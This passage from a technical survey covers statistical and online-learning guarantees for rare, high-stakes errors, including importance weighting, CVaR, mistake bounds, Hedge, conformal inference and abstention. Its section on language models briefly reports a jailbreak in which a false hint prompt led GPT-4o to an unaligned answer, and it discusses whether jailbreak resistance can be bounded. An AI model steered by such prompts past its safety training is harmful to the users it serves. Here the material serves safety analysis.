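A learner can keep every case and multiply each loss by a weight, instead of discarding cases. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) analyzes this method for a learner that trains on one distribution and is then used on another, the target. The weight of a case is its density under the target distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. When the stakes are known, the target distribution is D̂, so the weight is s(x)/s̄.

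Let M be the largest weight and V the average squared weight under D. For a finite hypothesis class H and n training cases, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H satisfies

> weighted error rate ≤ measured weighted error rate + 2ML/(3n) + √(2VL/n), where L = ln|H| + ln(1/δ).

In the running example, M is 500,000 and V is about 250,000. With a million rules, 99% confidence and a million training cases, the last two terms are about 6 and 3, too large to give a useful bound on an error rate. Reducing their sum to 0.1 takes about a billion cases, compared with 3,900 if all stakes were equal.

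Cortes and colleagues note that resampling needs M cases on average to yield one, so a million cases yield about two when M is 500,000. Weighting keeps the other cases but has the same problem, because the critical case still counts as much as all of them together. The estimate therefore depends largely on whether that case appears in the training set once, twice or not at all.

They also prove that no better proof could remove the dependence on V. If H contains a rule that is always wrong, then for large enough n there is a small fixed probability that the measured error rate of some rule is off by at least √((V − 1)/(4n)). In the running example, this lower bound on the error is still five percentage points with 25 million cases.

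The same paper illustrates this with a simulation in which the training and target data each formed two clusters, with different centers and spreads. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, importance weighting worked well. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error rate was still near 50% after 5,000 training cases, because a few outlying points had weights large enough to determine which rule the learner chose.

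A common remedy is to cap the weights, though Cortes and colleagues warn that this doesn't always help. Suppose the developers in the running example treat every stake above 1,000 as 1,000. Resampling then keeps about 1,001 cases instead of two, which makes the estimate steadier. But the cap ignores most of the critical case's stake. That case now makes up only 0.1% of the weighted distribution, so a rule with a weighted error rate of 0.1% can get it wrong.

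In large neural networks, weighting errors may have almost no effect on the finished model. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves this for linear models and wide neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. (ERM is empirical risk minimization, the standard practice of minimizing average loss on the training data.) The result holds whether the error weights are fixed or change during training.

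*Contextures* (2025) shows why in the linear case. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. The weights change how much of each input is added, but only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every training example exactly. Weighted and unweighted training both end there, and since the training errors are then zero, weighting them has no effect.

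Someone training such a model can still account for the stakes in other ways, such as collecting more high-stakes cases or applying Elkan's rule to the finished model's probabilities. Stopping training early preserves some effect of the weights, but the guarantee must then apply to the model as it was when training stopped, including any errors it still makes.

### Guarding against unknown stakes with CVaR

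If nobody can say which decisions matter most, a designer can assume that the worst-handled ones do and minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst α of cases. The share α is called the *tail fraction*. If α is 1% and there are 1,000 equally likely cases, it is the average of the ten largest losses. The general definition, which also works when the cutoff falls in the middle of a group of equal losses, is

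> CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(L − t, 0)] }.

At the minimum, t is the loss at the edge of the worst α, and the second term is the average amount by which losses in that tail exceed t. (Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − α.)

There is an equivalent definition in terms of an adversary. Suppose someone can reweight the cases to make the average loss as large as possible, but no case may have a weight above 1/α, and the weights must average 1. The best strategy is to give the maximum weight to the worst cases until the budget runs out, which happens after exactly a fraction α of them. The resulting average is the CVaR. In symbols,

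> CVaR_α(L) = the maximum of E[qL] over all weights q with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1.

These weights are density ratios, so bounding CVaR also bounds the expected loss under every distribution D′ that makes no case more than 1/α times as common as it is under D. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat CVaR training as an example of *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), in which a learner minimizes its expected loss under the worst distribution in a specified set.

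The weights can also represent stakes. If no stake exceeds 1/α times the average stake s̄, the expected stake-weighted error per decision is at most s̄ times the CVaR of the error. The designer only has to know how large the largest stake can be relative to the average, not which cases have high stakes.

If an adversary chooses when to act, the guarantee holds only up to a limit set by the tail fraction α. With α at 1%, the guarantee for a bank's fraud detector would hold if criminals made any type of payment up to 100 times as common as before. The bank can check whether payments stay within this limit by monitoring how often each type occurs. But a criminal who concentrates on one rare type can easily exceed a factor of 100, and one who invents a new type exceeds any factor.

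### Why CVaR adds nothing for right-or-wrong answers

Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and a fixed rule has error rate e. If e is at least α, there are enough errors to fill the whole worst fraction, and the average loss there is 1. If e is smaller than α, the worst fraction contains all the errors, which take up a share e/α of it, and correct answers fill the rest. Therefore

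> CVaR_α = min(1, e/α).

The right-hand side depends on the rule only through e. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a deterministic classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, so minimizing CVaR directly gains nothing. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that a broad family of DRO methods ranks classifiers in the same order as average error does, except where the worst-case loss has already reached 1.

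CVaR therefore gives the same limits as the table in the previous section, with α in place of the share of critical cases. In the running example, the largest stake is 500,000 times the average, so α has to be two in a million, and the bound on the expected cost equals the entire stake.

Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the classifier choose its answers partly at random. Suppose five models each have an accuracy of 90%, and at least four of them are right on every case. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at a tail fraction of 10%. If the system instead picks one of the five at random for each decision, no case has more than a 20% chance of an error, so the CVaR falls to 0.2 while the average accuracy stays at 90%.

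The method builds such a mixture by repeatedly raising the weights of cases that the existing models get wrong and training another model on the reweighted data. It had better tail performance than deterministic methods on four benchmark datasets.

Choosing the model at random protects against an adversary who must pick the input before knowing which model will answer, because the adversary can no longer find an input that always causes an error. But a 20% chance of error on a critical decision is still far too high for most purposes, and an attacker who can retry the same input needs only five attempts on average to cause an error.

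Another solution is to restrict the reweighting. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight individual cases, and propose adding assumptions about how the distribution can change. The simplest is that only the sizes of known groups change. Suppose emergency patients make up 10% of a hospital's cases. One rule errs only on emergency patients, and on 10% of them, which is 1% of all patients. Another rule errs on 2% of patients in every group. At a tail fraction of 10%, CVaR is 10% for the first rule and 20% for the second, so the first looks better. But the worst group's error rate is 10% for the first and 2% for the second, so the second looks better by that measure. This reversal is possible because the designer specified which patients belong to each group.

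### What CVaR adds when losses vary in size

CVaR is more useful when the loss measures how much damage an error does. For example, one drug-dosing system might cause a loss of 1 for every patient, while another causes no loss for 99% of patients and a loss of 100 for the other 1%. Both have an average loss of 1, but at a tail fraction of 1%, CVaR is 1 for the first system and 100 for the second.

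It doesn't follow that any small tail fraction will do. The running example shows why, if the loss of an error is its stake and the system makes 1,000 errors:

| Worst fraction of the million cases | Average loss there if all errors are ordinary | Average loss there if one error is critical |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,001 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

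In the first three rows, the last column is always 1,001 times the middle one. If all the cases with any loss fit inside the worst fraction α, CVaR equals the average loss divided by α, so it ranks systems exactly as the average does. In this example, CVaR only rescales the average unless α is below 0.1%. When α is one in a million, CVaR depends only on the single worst case, and any bound on it below 1,000,000 would rule out an error on the critical decision.

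### How much data a CVaR guarantee takes

Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, give a guarantee for the rule with the lowest CVaR on the training data. If losses are between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's true CVaR exceeds the best in the class by at most

> (1/α) · (4R + 2B(2 + √ln(2/δ))/√n).

R is the *Rademacher average*, a measure of how well the losses of rules in the class can match random plus and minus signs. For most standard classes it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound scales as 1/(α√n). Keeping the same bound when the tail fraction is ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as much data.

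For finite classes, *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) improves on this by proving that the excess is at most a constant times B√(ln(2|H|)/(nα)). A tenfold reduction in the tail fraction therefore requires only ten times as much data for the same bound. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the variance. Let t be the threshold in the definition of CVaR. Since CVaR can't exceed B, the amount by which losses exceed t averages at most αB over all cases, and its variance is at most αB². The error in estimating that average from n cases is therefore about B√(α/n). The definition divides the average by α, so the error becomes about B/√(nα), where nα is roughly the number of cases in the tail.

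With a million cases, 10,000 inform the estimate if the tail fraction is 1%, but only one does if it is one in a million. At the smaller fraction, bringing the excess down to 10% of B for a class of a million rules takes about 1.5 billion cases, ignoring the constant. Under the older rate, it would take a million times as many.

Mansouri also calculates the exact maximum change that a single record can make to the measured CVaR. It is B divided by nα, or B if nα is less than 1. In the running example at a tail fraction of one in a million, one record can move the measured value from 0 to 1,000,000. To protect privacy, an algorithm must add noise on that scale to hide each person's record, and the records that most need hiding are often the unusual ones that determine the tail.

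All these bounds assume that losses have a known maximum. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. Smaller values of λ allow more extreme losses. The excess then shrinks as n^(−λ/(1+λ)), and they prove that this rate is the best possible. Halving the excess takes 4 times as much data if λ is 1, 8 times as much if λ is 0.5, and 2,048 times as much if λ is 0.1. More data reduces the excess very slowly if losses resemble those from wars or financial crises, where one event can exceed all the previous ones combined.

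Extreme losses can also make the learner's choice unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example with two rules, one of which truly has a lower CVaR, where changing a single observation can switch which rule the learner picks. The probability of such a dataset falls only as a power of the sample size. A developer can test whether the choice depends on one observation by removing the observation with the largest loss, training again, and checking whether the learner picks a different rule.

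Minimizing CVaR also takes more computation than minimizing the average loss. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues show that reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient calculations, where α is the tail fraction, compared with 1/ε² for the average loss, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. When α is one in a million, minimizing CVaR takes roughly a million times as many gradient calculations.

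The experimental evidence is mixed. Levy and colleagues trained linear models on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, and DRO improved on ordinary training in both. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to classify small images and found that after about 40 passes through the data, CVaR training had a worse CVaR on new images than ordinary training did. Penalizing the variation in losses worked at least as well as minimizing CVaR directly and was more stable. Lee and colleagues tested tail fractions from 20% to 80%, so their experiment provides little evidence about the tiny fractions that matter for a critical decision.

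### When the stakes are wrong, shifting or missing

Cost weighting assumes that the stakes of each case are known, but often nobody knows them until after the decision. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Zadrozny on problems where the system has to estimate both costs and probabilities for new cases. Estimating costs brings back the original problem, because an estimator can be accurate on average and still badly underestimate the stakes of the one critical decision.

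An operator can detect this by recording each predicted stake next to the loss that followed. The largest underestimates are more informative than the average one. A loss above Z proves that the resampling was wrong, because that case would have needed a survival probability above 1. Both signs appear only after a loss, so they are most useful where moderate losses are common enough to reveal errors in the estimates before a severe loss occurs.

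Stakes can also depend on what the system does, but the derivation of the reduction treats s(x) as fixed. For example, a grid controller that saves money by running power lines close to capacity raises the stakes of its later decisions. The training data may therefore reflect conditions created by the old policy that the new policy will change.

Cortes and colleagues point out a related problem in lending. Lenders have records of whether approved customers defaulted but none for the people they rejected, so nobody has measured the losses from a new rule that approves some of those people.

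To check for this, an operator can apply the new rule to a small random share of decisions and compare the stakes with those under the old rule. A difference shows that the stakes depend on the rule. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they don't, because some effects build up only when the new rule applies to every decision. A later section covers versions of CVaR for sequences of decisions in which each action affects what happens next.

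The most serious failure of weighting errors by cost occurs when the critical case is missing from the data, leaving no example to weight. CVaR has the same limitation, because its adversary can only reweight cases that D produces. Hu and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of DRO, so a case with zero probability in training must also have zero probability in the worst distribution.

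Even if critical cases make up one millionth of D, a random sample of a million cases has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer who sets Z from the data would then conclude that the highest stake is 1 and keep every case. The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, doesn't reveal this problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of cases that influence the result. With one critical case in the sample, it would be 4, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but with none it is a million.

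A better check is to track the largest loss as the dataset grows. If it keeps rising, the data don't yet include the worst cases, and a CVaR computed from them is probably too low. A steady maximum is less informative, because in the running example the largest loss can stay at 1 for hundreds of thousands of errors before one has a loss of 1,000,000.

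## Bounding errors when an adversary chooses the order of cases

The average, weighted and tail bounds covered so far all depend on a distribution. A mistake bound holds even if an adversary watches the learner and picks the cases one at a time, provided the setting is realizable and someone corrects the learner after each mistake.

### Halving the candidates with each mistake

Littlestone (1988) describes the halving algorithm in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. The learner keeps a list of all the yes-or-no rules that have matched every correct answer so far. On each new case, it gives the answer that most of the listed rules give. When it learns the correct answer, it deletes the rules that got the case wrong, so each mistake the learner makes removes at least half the list.

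Suppose the list starts with one million rules. At most 500,000 remain after one mistake, at most 976 after ten, and only one after 19. The learner never deletes the correct rule, so the one that remains is correct and there can't be a 20th mistake. In general, the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the number of rules.

The same bound holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes. This is useful where people report errors but don't confirm correct answers. A 20th mistake, or an empty list, would prove that the correct rule was never in the class or that some of the feedback was wrong, but either problem may go unnoticed until then.

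The main limitation is computation. A class whose rules each take 1,000 bits to write down can contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules. The bound is then only 1,000 mistakes, but no computer could store a list of all the rules.

### The best possible mistake bound

For some classes a learner can do better than log₂ of the class size. Suppose there are five candidate rules for a power grid alarm. Each one watches a different sensor and sounds the alarm when that sensor shows red. (This is a concrete version of an example of Littlestone's.) An adversary can plan its cases as a tree:

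- Case A: only sensors 1 and 2 show red.
  - If the correct answer is "alarm", rules 1 and 2 survive. The next case is B, where only sensor 1 shows red. "Alarm" would leave rule 1, and "no alarm" would leave rule 2.
  - If the correct answer is "no alarm", rules 3, 4 and 5 survive. The next case is C, where only sensor 3 shows red. "Alarm" would leave rule 3, and "no alarm" would leave rules 4 and 5.

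Every path through the tree fits at least one rule, so the adversary can declare the learner's first two answers wrong, whatever they are, and still be consistent with some rule. Forcing a third mistake would require a complete tree with eight paths, each fitting a different rule, but the class has only five rules. The best possible mistake bound for this class is therefore two.

The depth of the deepest complete tree of this type is the *Littlestone dimension* of the class. Littlestone proved that it equals the best mistake bound any deterministic learner can achieve. The learner that achieves it works like the halving algorithm, but instead of giving the answer that most rules support, it gives the answer whose supporting rules have the deeper tree. Each mistake reduces the depth by at least one, because if the rules supporting each answer had a tree of full depth, the two trees would join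 into one that is a level deeper than the deepest possible.

Two classes of a million rules each show how much the dimension can vary. In one, each rule sounds the alarm when a reading is above its own cutoff. An adversary can force 19 mistakes by repeatedly picking a reading near the middle of the remaining cutoffs. In the other, each rule sounds the alarm on exactly one of a million possible cases. A learner that stays silent until it is wrong makes one mistake, since that mistake reveals the correct rule.

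The second class also shows that the learner with fewer mistakes can have the larger total loss. The learner's only mistake is the missed alarm. If a missed alarm carries a loss of 1,000,000 and a false alarm a loss of 1, its total loss is 1,000,000. A learner that sounds the alarm on every case until it has seen the real one could raise 999,999 false alarms but would never miss the real one. Its total loss would then be 999,999, which is slightly smaller, even though its mistake bound is almost a million times larger.

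### A coin flip at the critical decision

Littlestone stated clearly that the bound doesn't restrict when mistakes occur. An adversary can repeat one familiar case for as long as it likes before introducing cases that the learner doesn't know how to handle. In the running example, it could show 999,999 cases on which all the rules agree, followed by the critical decision, on which they disagree. The learner would reach that decision without having made a mistake, and could still make all 19 that the bound allows.

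A better algorithm can't fix this. Suppose two rules have survived, and they disagree about the critical decision. Let a fair coin decide which one is correct. The learner has seen the same data in either case, so it answers "yes" with the same probability p whichever rule is correct. Therefore

> Pr[error] = ½ · (1 − p) + ½ · p = ½.

Any learner that has to answer is wrong half the time, however much computing power it has, and its expected loss on this decision is 500,000. More data would help only if they included a case on which the two rules disagree. A designer with good grounds for giving one rule a probability of 99.9% could reduce the risk to 0.1%, but the guarantee would then depend on those grounds. A learner that may decline to answer also avoids the bound, as the next section explains.

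Answering at random does reduce the expected total number of mistakes. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, prove that the lowest expected total a learner can guarantee is half the average depth of the adversary's tree, where a fair coin picks the branch at each level and the adversary chooses the tree with the greatest average depth. With two rules the tree has one level, so the expected total is ½, as in the coin-flip argument. For the five sensor rules the best expected total is 1.125 instead of 2, and for any class of a million rules it is less than 10. These figures assume the adversary can't predict the learner's random choices. An adversary who could would again make every contested answer wrong.

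### Adding stakes to Hedge

If no rule is perfect, the halving algorithm may delete them all. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced the standard alternative, Hedge, which never deletes a rule. Hedge gives each rule, or "expert", a weight of e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a learning rate, and follows a rule picked at random with probability proportional to its weight.

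Hedge's randomness is important. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes two experts whose losses alternate so that whichever is ahead is about to be wrong. A learner that always follows the leader has a regret of about half the number of decisions, or about 500,000 over a million decisions. Hedge's regret on the same sequence is at most 589.

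They prove the bound for losses between 0 and 1. If the loss at step t can be as large as a stake sₜ, the same proof gives

> expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/8) · Σₜ sₜ²,

where K is the number of rules. The first term is the cost of finding the best rule, which falls as η rises. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to recent losses, which grows with η. The best choice of η makes the terms equal and gives a bound of √(½ · ln K · Σₜ sₜ²).

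With a million rules and a million decisions that each have a stake of 1, the bound is about 2,600, or 0.26% of the total stakes. In the running example, the sum of the squared stakes is just over 10¹², almost all of it from the critical decision, and the bound rises to about 2.6 million. That is more than the total stakes of just under 2 million, so the guarantee doesn't rule out anything.

Even a tight bound would be large. With only two rules, this bound is about 589,000, and the coin-flip argument shows that no learner can guarantee less than 500,000.

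Tuning Hedge for the critical decision also makes it worse at ordinary ones. The η that minimizes the bound is about 0.00001. With that value, a rule that has made 1,000 ordinary errors still has 99% of the weight of a rule that has made none, so Hedge hardly learns from ordinary decisions.

De Rooij and colleagues developed a version called AdaHedge that adjusts η as it goes and doesn't need to know the range of losses in advance. It can therefore be used when nobody knows the largest stake beforehand, but it can't get below the coin-flip limit.

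A treacherous hypothesis does especially well under Hedge, which reduces its weight only after it has done harm. A later section covers a version of Hedge that can query a mentor.

### Regret on intervals and selected decisions

Total regret can also hide a long run of errors. Suppose one rule is right for the first 500,000 of a million decisions and wrong for the rest, and a second rule does the reverse. A learner that always follows the first rule has zero regret, because neither rule does better overall, but it gets the last 500,000 decisions wrong.

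*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) bounds regret on every interval at once. Its method divides time into blocks of one decision, blocks of two, blocks of four and so on, and starts a fresh copy of an ordinary learner at the beginning of each block. A Hedge-like procedure gives more weight to the copies that are doing well. After a sudden change, a copy that started recently isn't influenced by old data, so it soon receives most of the weight. By the millionth decision only about 20 copies are running, which keeps the computation manageable.

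The regret on an interval grows roughly with the square root of its length, as it would for a learner that ran on that interval alone. But the constants in the proven bound are large. With a million rules, near the end of a million decisions, the bound is about 620 times the square root of the interval's length (using natural logarithms), so it allows an error on every decision unless the interval is longer than about 390,000 decisions. The method probably does much better in practice, but an operator who needs a proof can't rely on that.

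The method also requires knowing the loss that every rule would have incurred. Daniely and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve this type of guarantee if it sees only the loss from its own answer. A lender has much the same problem if it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Critical decisions may be scattered instead of falling in one interval. The *sleeping experts* setting handles this by letting each rule be active on only some decisions and counting regret against it only on those decisions. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that a learner can treat an inactive rule as if it had the same loss as the learner itself, so regret against the rule does not change. The natural target is regret on the order of the square root of the number of decisions on which the rule is active.

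*Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) treats intervals, sleeping experts and groups of people as special cases of regret on chosen subsequences. The learner doesn't need to know the subsequences in advance, so an operator could mark decisions as critical as they arise.

This helps when critical decisions are fairly common. If an operator marks 10,000 decisions as emergencies, and the constants are as good as Hedge's, the regret on them is at most about 263, or 2.6%. If the operator marks only one, the same formula gives a bound of 2.6, which is useless because one decision can produce at most one error. Better constants wouldn't solve this, because the coin-flip argument shows that an adversary can force a regret of at least ½ on any single decision.

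### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal inference turns a prediction into a set of answers that should contain the correct one at least a stated share of the time. For example, a grid operator might get a range for tomorrow's peak demand instead of a single number. The method scores how far past outcomes were from their predictions, then includes every answer whose score would not be unusually high. If the order of the cases carries no information, the chance that the set misses the correct answer is at most a chosen level α at each step.

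An adversary who chooses the order breaks that assumption. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by adjusting the sets after every outcome. They replace α with a working value αₜ, which changes according to

> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the next set larger, while a success raises αₜ slightly and makes the next set smaller. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. The value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

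This gives a guarantee with no assumptions about the data. Over any window of W decisions, the total change in αₜ is γ times the difference between αW and the number of misses. Since αₜ can't move by more than 1 + 2γ in total, the number of misses is at most αW + (1 + 2γ)/γ. With an α of 0.1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the second term is 202:

| Length of window | Highest possible share of misses |
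|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 200 or fewer | 100% |

An adversary can exploit the way αₜ rises after successes. If it supplies only easy cases, each success raises αₜ by 0.000005, and after about 200,000 of them αₜ passes 1. The prediction set is then empty, so the next case is certain to be a miss. The adversary could hold back the critical decision until then. The operator can detect the danger beforehand because αₜ will be far above its target, even though the record will show no misses.

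An operator who worries only about too many misses can prevent this by never letting αₜ rise above α. By the same argument, any window then has at most αW + 1.2 misses, so two misses can't occur within a few hundred decisions of each other. But with this step size, each miss when αₜ = α makes the method include every possible answer for about the next 800 decisions. The cap still allows one miss, which could be on the critical decision.

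Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that the tension between the long-run average and individual moments is general. If a perfectly calibrated method has a 0.1% chance of a miss on each of a million decisions, chance alone typically moves the total about 32 above or below the expected 1,000. A method that must keep the total closer to 1,000 has to make its sets too small after fewer misses than expected and too large after more.

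They measure the cost on independent data from a fixed distribution, by adding up the gap between the actual chance of a miss and α at each step. If the long-run rate only has to approach α as fast as 1/√T over T decisions, the total gap need not grow faster than √T, which is as good as ordinary conformal inference. If the rate has to approach α as fast as 1/T, as it does with a constant step size, the total gap grows in proportion to T, so the chance of a miss does not converge to α.

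Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 10% misses. They showed results for four, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its target on all 12. But the test averaged misses over windows of 500 trading days, so a method could miss on the 50 worst days of a crisis and still be exactly on target.

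Later versions adapt faster but don't solve this problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter time intervals. These become bounds on coverage if a small change in αₜ always changes the chance of a miss only slightly, but an adversary can violate that condition. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that also revises past residuals as new data arrive, but its assumption-free guarantee is still for the long-run average.

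### Bounds that hold at every moment at once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval, like the test calculation in an earlier section, is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. It therefore remains valid even if an adversary picks the sample size after seeing the data.

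The betting argument behind the earlier stopping rule for tests gives a simple example, for a system that has made no errors so far. Let pₜ be the chance of an error at step t, given everything that has happened before. The gambler now starts with 1, multiplies the capital by e^(pₜ) after each correct decision and loses everything at the first error. The odds never favor the gambler, because (1 − pₜ) · e^(pₜ) is at most 1, so with 95% confidence the capital stays below 20 and

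> p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ < ln 20 ≈ 3, at every n before the first error.

This bound holds even if the cases are dependent, the error rate changes, and an adversary chooses each case after seeing all the previous outcomes. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) covers the general connection between online learning and bounds that hold at all times.

After a million decisions without an error, the average chance of an error has been below three in a million. At most five of those decisions can have had an error chance of 60% or more. An operator can stop at any moment and rely on this bound, even if someone else chose the moment. But the bound covers only decisions already made. The next decision could have a 100% chance of error, because an adversary who knows of a case that the system always gets wrong can present it next.

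A confidence sequence therefore protects against a badly timed measurement, which is different from a badly timed error. It is most useful for monitoring, because an operator can check the error rate continuously and shut the system down as soon as the lower limit passes some threshold, without the frequent checks causing more false alarms than planned.

### Limiting how precisely an adversary can choose

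Mistake bounds allow an adversary to choose any case, which is sometimes too pessimistic. For example, a fraudster may be able to influence the size of a payment but not its exact timing or the other payments around it. A *smoothed adversary* instead chooses a distribution from which each case is drawn, and no case may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some base distribution. When σ is 1, the cases come from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary can choose almost freely.

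Suppose the correct rule sounds the alarm above some cutoff, which may be any real number between 0 and 1. An unrestricted adversary can keep choosing readings near the middle of the remaining range of possible cutoffs forever, so there is no mistake bound. A smoothed adversary can't choose readings that precisely. Each reading within the range splits it in two, and if the learner always assumes the cutoff is in the larger part, each mistake at least halves the range. If the base distribution is uniform and 1/σ is 100, then after 27 mistakes the chance that a reading falls in the remaining range is less than one in a million. The expected number of mistakes over a million decisions is therefore below 28.

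Smoothing also limits how often the adversary can present a particular case. If the critical case has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution and 1/σ is 100, the adversary can raise that probability to at most one in 10,000 at each step. This helps if the critical case is rare and comes up by chance. But over a million steps, the adversary could still produce it about 100 times on average, and the learner might get the first one wrong.

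The assumption fails if someone can submit exactly the input they choose, as anyone typing a prompt into a chatbot can. An operator can look for this by checking for repeats of inputs that should almost never occur, but this won't catch an attacker who needs to submit the input only once.

### Whether anyone can compute a mistake bound for a language model

All the mistake bounds above assume a known hypothesis class. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that computing such a bound is infeasible for language models. They treat each possible safe response as a rule that marks which tokens (words or pieces of words) belong to it. A model that generates a response one token at a time then resembles a learner, and the best bound on its mistakes is the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses.

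Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed earlier that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, even given a complete table of the rules. Their result assumes a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that developers can't predict how many mistakes a model will make on a restricted request. They also see a benefit, since attackers who don't know the safe responses would face the same difficulty and couldn't predictably break the model's alignment.

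The hardness result is about the worst possible tables, and the table for an actual model could be easier. A safety argument also needs only an upper limit, and for any finite class, log₂ of the number of rules provides one without a search through trees, though it may be far too high to be useful. The more serious gap, noted in the first section, is that a trained network may not carry out any algorithm with a mistake bound, in which case even the exact dimension wouldn't limit its errors.

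The benefit is also doubtful. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and finding it doesn't require knowing the largest number of mistakes a model could make. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a prompt with a false hint made GPT-4o give an answer that the paper counts as unaligned. The paper accepts that such attacks remain possible and claims only that an attacker who doesn't know a model's safe response will find it hard to steer the model toward the exact opposite of that response.

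UK AISI asks whether a version of the Littlestone dimension for learners that may give several answers at once could predict how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Researchers could test this experimentally without proving that the model follows any particular algorithm.

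## Letting the learner decline to answer

The coin-flip argument in the previous section applies only to a learner that must answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer and leaving the decision to a fallback or a person. With abstention, a guarantee can rule out wrong answers entirely and limit how often the learner abstains. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the stakes, because the learner makes no errors for an adversary to time.

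### Answering only when all surviving rules agree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this idea into a framework called KWIK learning. The environment picks the correct rule from the hypothesis class and then picks the cases one at a time, in any order. On each case, the learner either answers or says that it doesn't know, and it sees the correct answer only if it abstains. A run fails if the learner gives a single inaccurate answer. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the limit on abstentions must hold for every sequence of cases.

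If the class is finite and the feedback has no noise, a simple algorithm achieves this with no risk of failure. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps a list of surviving rules, but it answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it abstains, sees the correct answer and deletes the rules that got the case wrong. The correct rule is always on the list, so a unanimous answer must be right. The algorithm deletes at least one rule each time it abstains, so for a class H it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

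If two rules remain and disagree about the critical decision, this learner abstains, whereas the halving algorithm would guess. When it abstains, the loss is whatever the fallback causes.

### The price of zero mistakes

With one million rules, the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes and never abstains. The learner that waits for agreement makes no mistakes but may abstain 999,999 times.

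An adversary can force that number with the class from the previous section in which each rule gives an alarm on exactly one of a million cases. It presents the cases one at a time, and the correct answer is "no alarm" each time the learner abstains. The learner has to abstain because one remaining rule gives a different answer from the others, and the correct answer eliminates only that rule. After 999,999 abstentions, each of which leaves the decision to a person, one rule is left and the learner can answer the last case.

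The number of abstentions can't be lower than the best mistake bound, because a learner could always guess instead of abstaining. It can be far higher, even for simple classes. Suppose an alarm should sound only when every sensor in some unknown group shows red. With n sensors, a learner that has to answer makes at most n + 1 mistakes (41 for 40 sensors), but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions (roughly a million for 40 sensors).

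Other classes require few abstentions. Suppose the cost of using a road is a weighted sum of three features: tolls, hills and bridges. A learner has seen that a road with one of each costs 3 and that a road with only a toll costs 1. It can deduce that a road with a hill and a bridge costs 2, although it has never seen one. It can't work out the cost of a road with only a bridge, so it abstains on that. With d features and exact feedback, it abstains at most d times, even though there are infinitely many possible weightings.

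Noise increases the number of abstentions the learner needs. To estimate a single unknown probability to within ε, the learner needs (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ) abstentions, which is about 26,500 for an accuracy of one percentage point and a δ of 1%. The guarantee is also weaker, because one run in a hundred may now contain a wrong answer. If that answer falls on the critical decision, it adds 10,000 to the expected loss in the running example.

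### Allowing a few mistakes

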